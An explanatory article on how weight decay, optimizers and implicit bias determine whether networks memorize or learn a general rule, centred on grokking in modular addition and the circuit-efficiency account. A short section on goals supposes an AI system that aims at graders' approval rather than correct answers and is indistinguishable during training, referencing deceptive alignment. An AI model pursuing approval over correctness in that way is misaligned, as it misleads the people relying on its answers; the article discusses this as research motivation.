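# How regularization and optimizer choices decide which competing internal mechanism wins

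## Why a network can fit its training data in more than one way

A neural network computes its answers using a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights in small steps until the answers match a set of examples, the training data. Usually, many settings of the weights match these examples but give different answers on other inputs. Which of these settings training reaches depends on the size of the weights at the start, the rule that turns errors into weight changes, the size of each change, and any extra rule that shrinks the weights during training.

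Addition modulo a prime number $P$ is a small and well-understood case. The network receives two whole numbers $a$ and $b$ between 0 and $P-1$ and must give the remainder of $a+b$ after division by $P$, much as five hours after ten o'clock is three o'clock. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) used $P = 113$, which gives 12,769 possible pairs. They trained a one-layer transformer, a small network of the type behind current language models, on 30% of these pairs. Each number reaches the network as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input shows that 5 comes after 4.

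A network can get every training pair right either by storing about 3,800 separate answers, as in a lookup table, or by computing the sum. The stored answers are useless for the other 70% of pairs, where computing the sum still gives the right answer every time.

The rule in these networks turns each number into an angle on a circle, $w_k a$ with $w_k = 2\pi k/P$ for some whole number $k$, and adds the angles with trigonometric identities. It then gives every candidate answer $c$ a score proportional to $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$, which is largest when $c$ is the correct remainder. A single frequency $k$ barely separates the correct answer from some of the wrong ones, so the network sums the scores over several frequencies, five in the network that Nanda and colleagues analyzed. All five cosines equal 1 at the correct answer and largely cancel at the others.

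### Mechanisms, loss and weight norm

A mechanism, or circuit, is the part of a trained network's computation that produces its answers on a task. The lookup table and the trigonometric rule are two mechanisms, and both can contribute to one network's output at the same time.

That output is a list of scores called logits, one for each possible answer, and the network's answer is the one with the highest logit. The margin is the logit of the correct answer minus the highest logit among the wrong ones, so a positive margin means a correct answer. Training lowers a number called the loss, which measures how badly the logits fit the data. The usual choice for tasks of this kind is the cross-entropy loss over $D$ training examples,

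$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D} \log \frac{e^{o_i^{*}}}{\sum_y e^{o_i^{y}}},$$

where $\theta$ is the list of all weights, $o_i^{y}$ is the logit of answer $y$ on example $i$, and $o_i^{*}$ is the logit of the correct answer.

With two possible answers and a margin $m$, the loss on one example is $\log(1+e^{-m})$. That is about 0.13 at a margin of 2 and 0.018 at a margin of 4, and it never reaches zero. Even after the network answers every example correctly, training can lower the loss further by increasing the weights, which makes the logits larger. The competition between mechanisms can therefore continue long after the training accuracy has stopped changing.

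The weight norm $\|\theta\|$ is the overall size of the weights, the square root of the sum of their squares. Many training runs add a penalty on it, so that the quantity to minimize becomes

$$L(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|^2 ,$$

with the constant $\lambda$ setting the strength of the penalty. The first term pushes the weights up and the second pulls them down, and at any resting point the two must balance.

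### Update rules and the two forms of weight decay

The gradient $g_t$ is the list of partial derivatives of the loss with respect to each weight at step $t$. It points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so an optimizer moves the weights the other way. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) does this directly:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\, g_t .$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate. SGD estimates $g_t$ from a minibatch, a small random sample of the training examples, so each step is noisy. Plain gradient descent uses all the examples at every step.

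Adam, which Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, introduced, keeps two running averages for each weight, one of the gradient and one of its square:

$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1) g_t, \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2) g_t^2,$$

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\, \frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon}.$$

The hats mark a correction for both averages starting at zero: $\hat m_t = m_t/(1-\beta_1^t)$ and $\hat v_t = v_t/(1-\beta_2^t)$. The suggested settings are $\eta = 0.001$, $\beta_1 = 0.9$, $\beta_2 = 0.999$ and $\epsilon = 10^{-8}$. Because of the division, a weight with tiny gradients can move about as far in one step as a weight with huge ones, and multiplying every gradient by the same constant leaves the update almost unchanged. Muon, another optimizer, treats a whole matrix of weights at once and evens out the strength of its update across directions. *Tune the Baseline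 First* (2026) reports that developers now use Muon for the hidden-layer matrices of large language models.

Weight decay shrinks the weights a little at every step, and it can enter the update in two places. Coupled decay, also called L2 regularization, adds the gradient of the penalty, $\lambda\theta_t$, to the gradient of the loss before the optimizer sees either. For SGD this gives

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,(g_t + \lambda\theta_t) = (1-\eta\lambda)\,\theta_t - \eta\, g_t .$$

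The right-hand side is already the decoupled form, in which the shrinkage happens separately from the gradient step. For plain SGD, then, the choice makes no difference. For Adam it does. Write $A(\cdot)$ for Adam's normalized step, computed from whatever stream of gradients it receives:

$$\text{coupled:}\quad \theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,A(g_t + \lambda\theta_t)$$

$$\text{decoupled:}\quad \theta_{t+1} = (1-\eta\lambda)\,\theta_t - \eta\,A(g_t)$$

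In the coupled version, Adam divides the decay by the typical gradient size, as it does the rest of the gradient. Take two weights that both equal 1, with $\lambda = 0.01$ and gradients that fluctuate around zero with a typical size of 10 for the first weight and 0.1 for the second. Each step, coupled decay shrinks the first weight by roughly $0.001\eta$ and the second by roughly $0.1\eta$, a hundredfold difference, while decoupled decay shrinks both by $0.01\eta$.

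Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, proved that no choice of L2 penalty strength is equivalent to weight decay for an optimizer that scales each weight's update differently. Their decoupled variant, AdamW, cut test error on image classification by a relative 15%. They kept the decay independent of the learning rate. Common software, including PyTorch's *Muon*, multiplies the two, as do the formulas here, so the decay weakens whenever a schedule lowers the learning rate.

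According to *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026), the main benefits of weight decay in large models are steadier training and a lower final loss. Developers of these models may therefore not be using it to keep the weights small for its own sake. This is one reason to be careful when applying results about weight decay in small networks to large ones.

### Three ways for a mechanism to win

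Training may build one mechanism faster than another. It may also end up with the mechanism that incurs a smaller penalty because it reaches the same logits with smaller weights, or keep the one that persists under noisy updates. These three factors can favor different mechanisms.

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) tests the effects of learning speed and efficiency in a simulation with two fixed lookup tables. The general table was right on all inputs and the memorizing table only on the training inputs, and gradient descent learned how strongly to use each. When the general table was more efficient but slower to learn, the memorizing table dominated first and the general one later replaced it. When both were learned equally fast, the general table was at least as strong throughout, and test loss fell together with training loss. When the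 general table was both slower to learn and less efficient, it never grew. Because the tables were fixed by hand, the simulation shows only that differences in speed and efficiency are enough to produce these outcomes, not that real networks work this way.

For a single weight near a minimum with curvature $h$, a gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies the distance from the minimum by $(1-\eta h)$. The distance shrinks, and the minimum is stable, only if $h < 2/\eta$; at a sharper minimum, every step overshoots by more than the last. An optimizer may therefore be unable to stay at a solution that fits the data perfectly. *Towards a Mathematical Understanding of Neural Network-Based Machine Learning* (2020) describes a network trained on FashionMNIST, a set of small clothing images, with plain gradient descent until it was close to a minimum. After a switch to SGD, the network left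 that minimum and settled in a different one with slightly lower test error.

Cases like this support the common view that SGD noise favors flat minima, where small changes to the weights barely affect the loss. But this preference is not universal. *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (2026) gives a solvable model in which SGD can drift toward sharper solutions, depending on the noise in the labels.

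Explicit regularization is a penalty written into the training objective. Implicit bias is a training method's tendency, without any such penalty, to reach some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well. The standard example comes from *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017), which studies linear classifiers on data that a flat boundary can divide without error. If there are more input dimensions than examples, infinitely many boundaries do so. Gradient descent without a penalty still converges to one direction for the weights, the one with the largest margin for a given weight norm. The norm grows without limit, and the direction settles very slowly, long after the training error has reached zero. The proof covers only linear models and a restricted deep case, so the result is a guide to how ordinary deep networks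 behave but isn't guaranteed to hold for them.

The broader term is inductive bias. *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias* (Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the factors other than the data that influence the solution a network finds. These include explicit penalties, implicit bias, the architecture and the initial weights.

Path dependence is the degree to which the final solution depends on the order in which the network learned things. If path dependence is high, a mechanism that forms early can permanently block its competitors, so how quickly each mechanism forms matters most. If it is low, the network reaches the same solution regardless of what it learned first, and that solution might be predictable from properties of the finished solutions, such as their weight norm. *Path Dependence in ML Inductive Biases*, a post on the Alignment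 Forum, describes both possibilities without firmly favoring either.

In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained small networks on a family of tasks that includes modular addition. Every run learned the same kind of algorithm, but the components it used (for modular addition, the frequencies) and the order in which they appeared varied with the random seed. So we can sometimes predict the kind of algorithm a network will learn without being able to predict which version.

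### Grokking as the experimental setting

Most experiments on competing mechanisms use grokking, in which a network generalizes long after it has fitted its training data. Power, Burda and colleagues first reported it in *Grokking* (2022), using transformers with about 400,000 parameters. In their best-known run, they trained a network on half of all equations for division modulo 97. Training accuracy was close to perfect within 1,000 steps, but accuracy on the remaining equations hardly rose above chance for the first 100,000 steps and took nearly a million to catch up.

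Power and colleagues also compared training settings on a harder task, composing permutations of five objects. Weight decay had the largest effect, more than halving the data the network needed to generalize compared with most other interventions. Decay toward the initial weights instead of zero also helped, but somewhat less, which suggests that small weights are only part of the reason decay works. Noise in the updates also helped, and the learning rate had to fall within about a tenfold range for the network to generalize at all.

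Grokking can occur without weight decay, as it did in Power and colleagues' million-step run with Adam. But Nanda and colleagues found that their networks did not grok on modular arithmetic without weight decay or some other regularization. These results are compatible because the two groups used different networks and batch sizes, and Power and colleagues extended their run to show how late generalization can begin. Weight decay appears to speed up a change that other influences can also cause, sometimes too slowly for anyone to observe.

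The delay also depends on scarce data. With enough training examples, accuracy on new inputs rises along with training accuracy. The delay can occur outside arithmetic as well. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) induced it on image, language and molecule tasks and removed it from arithmetic ones.

Grokking is useful here because researchers can tell the competing mechanisms apart inside the network. Nanda and colleagues knew the five frequencies, so they could delete them from the logits and see what was left. In the finished network, removing any one of the five raised the loss sharply, while removing everything else lowered it by 70%. They then repeated the deletions on snapshots from earlier in training. For the first 1,400 epochs (passes through the training data), the network memorized, and the five frequencies played no part. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, its answers on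 the training data relied increasingly on the rule, with no visible change in test accuracy. Accuracy on new pairs jumped only between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, as the memorized part disappeared.

The sudden jump is therefore the late, visible end of a gradual replacement. Nanda and colleagues read the rule directly from the weights, but they identified the memorizing mechanism less directly, mainly as whatever still works once the rule is removed.

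The training method can determine which mechanism wins. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Aceituno and colleagues (2026) trained networks on addition modulo 31 with many combinations of optimizer and error signal. All the networks fitted the training pairs. Those trained with Adam on ordinary gradients went on to generalize, but those trained on only the sign of each gradient component, or on error signals sent back through fixed random matrices, stayed near zero test accuracy for 15,000 epochs.

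### Why the question matters for goals

Different goals can also fit the training data equally well. Suppose developers train an AI system on rewards from human graders who catch every mistake. A system that aims at correct answers and a system that aims at the graders' approval then earn the same reward on every training task. They behave differently once they are given a task on which the graders would approve a wrong answer. Observing the system during training does not reveal which goal it has, and *Distillation of How Likely Is Deceptive Alignment*, a summary of an argument by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, concludes that one has to reason about inductive biases instead. Results on weight decay and optimizers are among the few existing measurements of such biases, but they come mostly from tasks like modular addition, where researchers had a formula to look for in the weights,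 which they do not have for a goal.

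## How weight decay favors the mechanism that needs smaller weights

Even after a network fits its training data, the cross-entropy loss pushes its weights to grow, while weight decay shrinks them. Varma and colleagues explain grokking by comparing how large the weights must be for a lookup table and for a general rule to reach the same margin.

Suppose a network contains both mechanisms. When training settles, strengthening either one slightly must reduce the loss by as much as it increases the penalty. A mechanism that produces more logit per unit of weight norm reduces the loss more for the same penalty, so gradient descent can lower the total by strengthening it and weakening the other. The network's answers on the training data stay the same during this shift, but its answers on new inputs change because only the rule gets them right.

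### Circuit efficiency and the three conditions

To compare two mechanisms, Varma and colleagues scale both until they produce the same average logit, then compare their weight norms $P$. The mechanism with the lower $P$ is more efficient. They don't use the ratio of logit to norm because scaling a mechanism's weights changes that ratio. In a network with several layers, doubling every weight more than doubles the output.

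Take a rule and a lookup table that both reach a margin of 4, the rule at a squared norm of 50 and the table at 200. With $\lambda = 0.001$, the penalties are

$$\frac{0.001}{2}\times 50 = 0.025 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{0.001}{2}\times 200 = 0.100 .$$

With two possible answers, the cross-entropy is 0.018 per example for both the rule and memorization, so the total loss is 0.043 for the rule and 0.118 for memorization. A network that has only memorized could lower its loss by at most 0.018 by fitting its data better, but could lower it by 0.075 by switching to the rule.

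On this account, grokking occurs when a generalizing mechanism exists alongside a memorizing one, is more efficient, and is learned more slowly. Efficiency alone does not produce a delay. Varma and colleagues claim that these conditions are sufficient for grokking, but not that they are necessary.

Their simulation with two fixed lookup tables controlled speed and efficiency separately. The strength of each table was the product of two trainable numbers. The gradient for one number is proportional to the other, so a small starting value makes a table slow to grow. The general table started with a value of 0.005 and the memorizing table with 1. At equal output, the general table had a norm of 1 and the memorizing table had a norm of 2. The general table did not grow noticeably until about step 2,500, and the total norm fell as it took over. Raising the general table's norm to 4 kept it from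 ever growing, and giving both tables the same starting value removed the delay. They did not simulate a task without a general mechanism, where test accuracy could not have risen.

### One winner or a mixture

Should decay remove the less efficient mechanism completely, or only weaken it? The answer depends on how fast a mechanism's output grows with its weights. Consider a network with $\kappa$ layers, no constant terms, and ReLU units, which pass positive inputs on unchanged and output zero for negative ones. Multiplying all its weights by $c$ multiplies its output by $c^{\kappa}$. Varma and colleagues therefore model a mechanism of strength $w_i$ as having the norm $w_i^{1/\kappa}P_i$, and the quantity to minimize becomes

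$$L\Big(\sum_i w_i\Big) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i \big(w_i^{1/\kappa} P_i\big)^2 .$$

All the mechanisms give the same logits on the training data, so the loss depends only on their total strength, and the penalty alone determines how that strength is divided. The paper's Theorem D.4 gives the division with the smallest penalty. If $\kappa \ge 2$, all the strength goes to the most efficient mechanism. If $\kappa < 2$, every mechanism gets a share proportional to $P_i^{-2\kappa/(2-\kappa)}$.

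The squared norms from the example, 50 for the rule and 200 for the table, show why. At the same total margin, the combined squared norm is:

| $\kappa$ | Table only | Rule only | 80% rule, 20% table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 50 | 40 |
| 2 | 200 | 50 | 80 |
| 3 | 200 | 50 | 111 |

With $\kappa = 1$, the weight decay penalty grows with the square of the strength, so a little of the lookup table adds almost no penalty, and the mixture has a smaller penalty than the rule alone. With $\kappa = 2$, each unit of strength adds a fixed penalty, so there is no reason to use the mechanism with the larger penalty per unit. With $\kappa = 3$, each further unit adds less penalty than the one before, which favors putting all the strength in one mechanism. The simulation used $\kappa = 1.2$, for which the theorem predicts a general table eight times as strong as the memorizing one.

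The theorem describes the lowest possible total, which gradient descent may not reach. With $\kappa = 3$, moving 1% of the strength from the table to the rule raises the squared norm from 200 to about 201, even though moving all of it would lower the norm squared to 50. A network that has fully memorized could therefore keep using the table. The theorem also assumes that the mechanisms use separate weights. Transformers do not have a single value of $\kappa$, so only experiments can show whether they end up with one mechanism or a mixture.

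### Why more data makes memorizing costlier

Suppose we add one more example to the data of a network that has finished training. If the network has learned a rule that already predicts the new answer, its loss and weights hardly change. If it relies on a lookup table, it needs extra weight to store the answer. The norm of the rule should therefore be the same for any number of training examples, while the norm of the lookup table should grow with each one.

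For a handful of examples, the table probably needs smaller weights than the rule. As the dataset grows, there should be a size at which both need equally large weights. Varma and colleagues call this the critical dataset size. Weight decay favors the rule well above this size and the table well below it. If the complete set of possible inputs is small, the table may need smaller weights at every dataset size.

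Changing the strength of decay, $\lambda$, scales both penalties by the same factor, so it does not change which is larger. Varma and colleagues therefore predicted that the critical size would not depend on $\lambda$, as long as there is some decay.

*The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) attempts to derive the difference in weight norm between memorizing and generalizing solutions for modular addition. Its lower bound on the norm of any solution that fits the data grows with $\sqrt{K}$, where $K$ is the number of frequencies in the true function. Memorizing solutions spread over all $P$ frequencies, where $P$ is the modulus, and typically have norms of order $\sqrt{P}$. With 5 frequencies and a modulus of 113, the ratio of $\sqrt{P}$ to $\sqrt{K}$ would be nearly 5. The bound assumes that the network's output is linear in a fixed set of features near the solution, and the norm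 given for memorizing solutions is typical rather than a proven minimum.

### Measuring efficiency, ungrokking and semi-grokking

Varma and colleagues tested their predictions on addition modulo 113, using a one-layer transformer trained with AdamW. They measured how large the weights must be to memorize by training networks on random labels, which no rule can predict. To find how large the weights must be to compute the rule, they trained networks on large datasets and checked that the trigonometric pattern accounted for more than 95% of the size of the logits. They varied the weight decay, the dataset size and the random seed.

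As predicted, the memorizing networks had larger norms at a given logit when they had more examples to store, while the networks that had learned the rule had the same norm at every dataset size. Individual runs varied a lot, though, and the most efficient memorizing networks had smaller norms at the same logit than some that had learned the rule. Varma and colleagues suspect that some sets of frequencies are more efficient than others and that the initial weights determine which set a network finds.

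Random labels may also overstate how hard it is to memorize real sums, because a model can store one answer for both $a+b$ and $b+a$. *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* (2024) allowed for this by giving both orders the same random label. Larger models could memorize more of the 12,769 pairs, so a critical dataset size measured in one model may not hold for models of other sizes.

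A more surprising prediction concerns networks that have already learned the rule from plenty of data. If such a network continues training on a dataset below the critical size, the lookup table needs smaller weights than the rule, so the network should go back to memorizing. Varma and colleagues call this ungrokking. They trained networks on all the pairs, continued on a small subset, and saw test accuracy fall from 100% to nearly zero while training accuracy stayed perfect. Final test accuracy changed sharply within a narrow range of subset sizes, and at a given size it was almost the same for different decay strengths. Nine other tasks gave similar results, though in a few the transition did depend on decay strength. Neural networks often forget old skills when they train on new examples, but these subsets contained only pairs the networks had already trained on.

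Near the critical size, the two mechanisms should be about equally efficient, and training might settle on a mixture. The result would be semi-grokking, in which a network groks but reaches only a middling test accuracy. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks, ten at each of 20 dataset sizes between 1,500 and 2,050. At least six ended in clear semi-grokking, one of them at 83% test accuracy. Many others paused at a middling accuracy before moving on. One network with 1,532 examples stayed near 55% for ten million epochs and then rose to 100%. The theory allowed for semi-grokking but did not require it, and six clear cases in 200 runs are weak evidence. The ungrokking runs give better evidence for mixtures, because the ratio of the rule's logit to the table's rose steadily with dataset size, over six orders of magnitude.

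The ungrokking runs also showed that the critical size depends on the network's starting weights. One network trained from random weights needed about 2,000 examples to reach 70% test accuracy. Networks that already had the rule kept that accuracy with 800 to 1,000 examples. So some datasets are large enough for a network to keep the rule but too small for a new network to learn it. On small datasets, networks that started with the rule also ended at a lower training loss than those that started from random weights, so training from scratch had not reached the lowest loss available. Varma and colleagues concluded that a single critical dataset size is an oversimplification.

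*Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (2025) offers a different explanation of the same behavior. It analyzes modular addition and finds that the amount of data determines which stable solutions exist. Near the boundary between memorization and generalization, both kinds of solution can be stable, and training reaches the generalizing solution with a small learning rate and the memorizing solution with a large one. This account would explain why the starting point matters, which comparing norms alone does not.

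### Corrupted labels and the strength of decay

Experiments with wrong labels seem to contradict the claim that the strength of weight decay doesn't matter. In *To Grok or Not to Grok*, Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) trained a two-layer network with 500 hidden neurons on addition modulo 97. They replaced some of the training answers with random ones, so the network could fit all its training data only by memorizing exceptions to the rule. In their main example, they trained on half of all pairs, with 35% of the labels wrong.

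Without weight decay, the network learned the rule and memorized the wrong labels too, reaching nearly 100% accuracy on both training and test data. With a decay of 5, it memorized only some of the wrong labels. With a decay of 15, it memorized almost none. Test accuracy was 100%, but training accuracy was close to 65% because the network gave the true sum where the label was wrong. With a decay of 20, the network first learned the rule and then lost it as its weights shrank toward zero.

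Doshi and colleagues also identified the neurons responsible. The weights of a neuron that takes part in the rule follow a wave of a single frequency, so they scored each neuron by how closely its weights fit such a wave. When they removed the lowest-scoring neurons from the network trained without decay, it stopped reproducing the wrong labels but stayed accurate on test data. Removing the highest-scoring neurons instead had the opposite effect. Stronger decay left fewer low-scoring neurons and more high-scoring ones.

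Dropout, which switches off a random share of the neurons at each training step, had a similar effect in this network. Doshi and colleagues suggest that the rule tolerates missing neurons because many of the 500 share a frequency and can replace one another, while a lookup table has no such redundancy. If they are right, dropout can favor the same mechanism as weight decay for a different reason. Very high dropout prevented the network from learning either mechanism, and in transformers dropout mostly made it harder to fit the data at all. Batch normalization, which rescales neurons' outputs using each minibatch's statistics, left the memorizing neurons in place but reduced their influence on the answer.

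In these experiments, stronger weight decay reduced both the number of wrong labels the network memorized and the amount of data it needed to generalize.

The wrong labels explain most of the change in memorizing. Varma and colleagues compare mechanisms that fit the training data equally well, so $\lambda$ cancels. With wrong labels, the rule alone fits the data less well than the rule combined with memorized exceptions. Suppose memorizing the exceptions lowers the average loss by 0.5 and raises the squared norm by 100. The penalty then rises by $50\lambda$, so memorizing lowers the total loss only if $\lambda$ is below 0.01. The strength of decay therefore affects the outcome however long training lasts.

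Training time may add to the effect. In the runs with decay, the network first fitted all the labels and generalized, and only later dropped the wrong labels. So if a run with weak decay stops early, the two mechanisms could appear to coexist permanently. The loss function seems to matter less. Doshi and colleagues used squared error in their main runs and found similar outcomes with cross-entropy, though with cross-entropy only a narrow range of decay strengths made the network ignore the wrong labels.

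Wrong labels are a weaker explanation for the change in how much data the network needs. A complete lookup table and a rule with memorized exceptions both fit every label, so $\lambda$ should cancel again when the two are compared. Training time is a more plausible cause. Doshi and colleagues stopped after 2,000 steps, while some of Varma and colleagues' networks near the threshold took millions of epochs. Power and colleagues had already found that the smaller the dataset, the longer a network must train before it generalizes.

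Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026) give a theory of such cutoffs for squared error in *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*. After a network fits its data, its further progress depends on the product of the learning rate, the weight decay and the number of steps. So in a run of fixed length, a network with weaker decay may not generalize before training ends, even if it would with more steps. They trained networks on modular addition across an 84 by 90 grid of settings and found boundaries of the predicted shape. They also found that very strong decay prevents a network from fitting its data.

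But training time may not explain everything. At the learning rate of 0.01 that Doshi and colleagues used, multiplying the learning rate by a decay of 5 and 2,000 steps gives 100, which should leave decay plenty of time to act unless the network is very close to the threshold. Training time can easily explain the difference between no decay and some decay, but less easily a difference between decays of 5 and 15. Longer runs with wrong labels, across many dataset sizes, could settle this.

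The strength of decay can decide whether a network groks, even with correct labels. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) reports that a network of about 12,000 parameters, trained on 80% of the pairs for addition modulo 10, grokked in 20% of runs without decay, 27% at a decay of 0.01, 90% at 0.1 and none at 1.0, where it learned nothing useful. So the independence that Varma and colleagues found is best read as applying to long training with decay weak enough for the network to fit its data.

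### Later tests of the account

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 test parts of this account, often by measuring something other than the weight norm. In *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization*, Lee and No (2026) trained small transformers to fill in the score tables that biologists use to align two DNA sequences. They attached four random bits to each table, which the network could only memorize. As the dataset grew, memorizing these bits took longer, and the network learned the rule-based table first, even though it was much longer. This supports the idea that memorizing becomes harder with more data while learning a shared rule does not, but they measured training time rather than weight norm.

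Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, tested the condition that the rule must be slower to learn than the examples are to memorize. They measured how long transformers of different sizes took to learn modular division and to fit an equal amount of random data. Small models learned the division rule before they could have memorized the examples, and they generalized without delay even when they had room to memorize. Larger models memorized faster, and a delay appeared near the predicted size, where the two times were equal. Across ten moduli, the predicted and observed sizes ranked almost identically (a correlation of 0.988), although the delay began in models about a third smaller than predicted. As in Varma and colleagues' simulation, models did not grok without a head start for memorizing, but this test did not involve efficiency.

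Other penalties can also favor the general rule. In *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025) replaced ordinary weight decay with a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights, which favors solutions with many zeros, or with one that favors low-rank weight matrices. Networks still grokked on addition modulo 97, and with the absolute-value penalty the ordinary weight norm rose while they did. In a linear problem whose true solution had few nonzero entries, ordinary weight decay did not lead to the right answer. These results narrow the account of Varma and colleagues but do not contradict it. Their theorem covers other norms too, and a mechanism that incurs a small penalty under one norm may incur a large penalty under another.

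Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025), in *When Data Falls Short*, dispute this account and conclude that neither weight decay nor a falling weight norm is a primary cause of grokking. They trained one transformer on addition modulo 113 until it generalized, then used its output probabilities to help train another on addition modulo 107. The second transformer generalized from 20% of the pairs, which was too few without this help. It did so even without weight decay and while its weight norm rose.

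The result shows that neither is necessary. It is weaker evidence about efficiency, because the teacher's probabilities contain information that the labels do not, and the critical size for labels may not apply to them. A rising total norm is also expected without decay, since cross-entropy keeps falling as margins grow. In the same experiments, the network trained with decay on 30% of the pairs and no teacher generalized, but the one trained without decay did not within 15,000 steps.

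*Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) raises the more basic objection that the size of the weights need not reflect what the network computes. In a ReLU network, multiplying one layer by 10 and dividing the next by 10 leaves every output unchanged but can greatly change the norm. A norm measured during training may therefore include weight that no mechanism needs. In one of Varma and colleagues' runs, the logits of both mechanisms rose between epochs 200 and 1,500 while the total norm fell, possibly because the network was losing this unneeded weight. Comparing efficiencies makes most sense late in training, after weight decay has removed the excess.

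It is also unclear whether a smaller norm leads a network to the rule or whether finding the rule allows the norm to shrink. In *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025), which raises this question, networks whose weights were periodically rescaled to their original norm generalized quickly and reliably, so the total norm does not have to fall for a network to generalize. Efficiency could still matter in these networks, because moving weight from the table to the rule widens the margins when the norm is fixed.

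### Limits of the account

Varma and colleagues consider their explanation's dependence on weight decay its main weakness, since grokking can occur without weight decay. They suggest, but did not test, that the implicit bias of gradient descent favors the same mechanism and adds to the effect of weight decay. They also note that the weight norm is only one constraint on a network, and that mechanisms can compete for limited space in its internal signals or interfere with one another.

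Another limit is the task, modular addition, which seems to have two clearly separate families of mechanisms, one quick to learn but needing large weights and the other slow to learn but needing smaller ones. A language model needs spelling, grammar, arithmetic and much else, and Varma and colleagues expect the mechanisms for these to vary widely in speed and efficiency. None of these mechanisms fits the training data alone, so their norms can't be compared at the same output. Doshi and colleagues tried slightly more realistic data, the handwritten digits of MNIST. Weight decay again made a network ignore wrong labels, but they had no formula for the features it had learned and could not tell which neurons had memorized.

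## How weight norm sets the time of the switch

On modular addition, the weight norm rises while a network memorizes, then falls under weight decay. The network usually generalizes during the fall. Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, tracked the norm in a small network without attention, trained with AdamW. The norm peaked near step 340. For addition modulo 59, test accuracy reached 90% when the norm fell to about 55, whether the network trained on 30% or 65% of the pairs. At a weight decay of 3, changing the learning rate tenfold changed the time to generalize sevenfold, but the norm at which the network generalized changed by less than 1%.

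This norm was lower at higher weight decay (63 at a decay of 0.3 and 49 at a decay of 3) and grew with the modulus. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (Manir and Rupa, 2026) also found that networks generalized at a similar norm, though the pattern was looser. The norm at grokking varied by 14.5% across five networks of equal width. The choice of activation function changed how fast the norm fell but not the value at which the network generalized.

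Liu and colleagues had proposed an explanation for such a threshold in *Omnigrok*. They plotted the lowest loss a network can reach at each weight norm. Training loss forms an L, high at small norms and low above a certain norm. Test loss forms a U, low only in a middle range they call the Goldilocks zone. A network that fits its training data with a norm above the zone therefore generalizes badly until weight decay brings the norm down. If this explanation is right, the delay before it generalizes is the time the norm takes to fall to the zone.

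### The delay when the norm is free to fall

*The Geometry of Grokking* (2025) shows the process in a model with two weights, $\hat y = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, and a single training example, $1+1=2$. Every pair of weights that sums to 2 fits this example. For instance, $(2.5, -0.5)$ fits, but it gives 3.5 for $2+3$. Of these pairs, $(1,1)$ has the smallest norm, and it adds correctly. In training, the loss fell almost to zero within 10 steps. Weight decay then moved the weights along the line of fitting pairs toward $(1,1)$. This took a few hundred steps, and longer with weaker decay.

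*A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) proves that more general models also go through these two stages when the weight decay $\lambda$ is very small. They first fit the data, and after a time of about $1/\lambda$ they start to drift toward solutions that still fit the data but have smaller norms. The proof covers only optimization, so it does not guarantee that the smaller-norm solution generalizes.

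A rough formula for the delay follows from the decoupled update. Once the network fits its data, the gradient of the loss is close to zero and mostly the shrinkage remains:

$$\theta_{t+1} \approx (1-\eta\lambda)\,\theta_t .$$

If the norm is $N_{\text{mem}}$ when the network has memorized, then after $t$ more steps it is about $e^{-\eta\lambda t}N_{\text{mem}}$. Setting this equal to $N_{\text{post}}$, the norm after generalization, gives

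$$t \approx \frac{1}{\eta\lambda}\,\log\frac{N_{\text{mem}}}{N_{\text{post}}} .$$

With learning rate $\eta = 0.001$ and weight decay $\lambda = 1$, the weight norm takes about 1,100 steps to fall to one third of its starting value. Doubling $N_{\text{mem}}$ adds about 690 steps, and halving $\lambda$ doubles the delay.

*The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* derives a law of this form, up to a constant factor, and tests it on a one-layer transformer. The main test varied the weight decay on addition modulo 97, with ten runs at each setting. The last column below shows what the formula gives for the measured norms. The step counts in the third column also include the time to memorize, which ranged from several hundred to about a thousand steps.

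| Decay $\lambda$ | Runs that grokked | Mean steps to generalize | Squared norm, memorized → end | Delay from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0 of 10 | – | 14,808 → 15,060 | – |
| 0.01 | 0 of 10 | – | 14,686 → 11,877 | – |
| 0.1 | 10 of 10 | 12,700 | 13,419 → 1,942 | 9,700 |
| 0.3 | 10 of 10 | 4,900 | 10,272 → 970 | 3,900 |
| 0.5 | 10 of 10 | 3,150 | 6,225 → 568 | 2,400 |
| 1.0 | 10 of 10 | 2,100 | 2,648 → 266 | 1,150 |
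| 2.0 | 3 of 10 | 43,667 | 599 → 602 | 0 |
| 5.0 | 0 of 10 | – | – | – |

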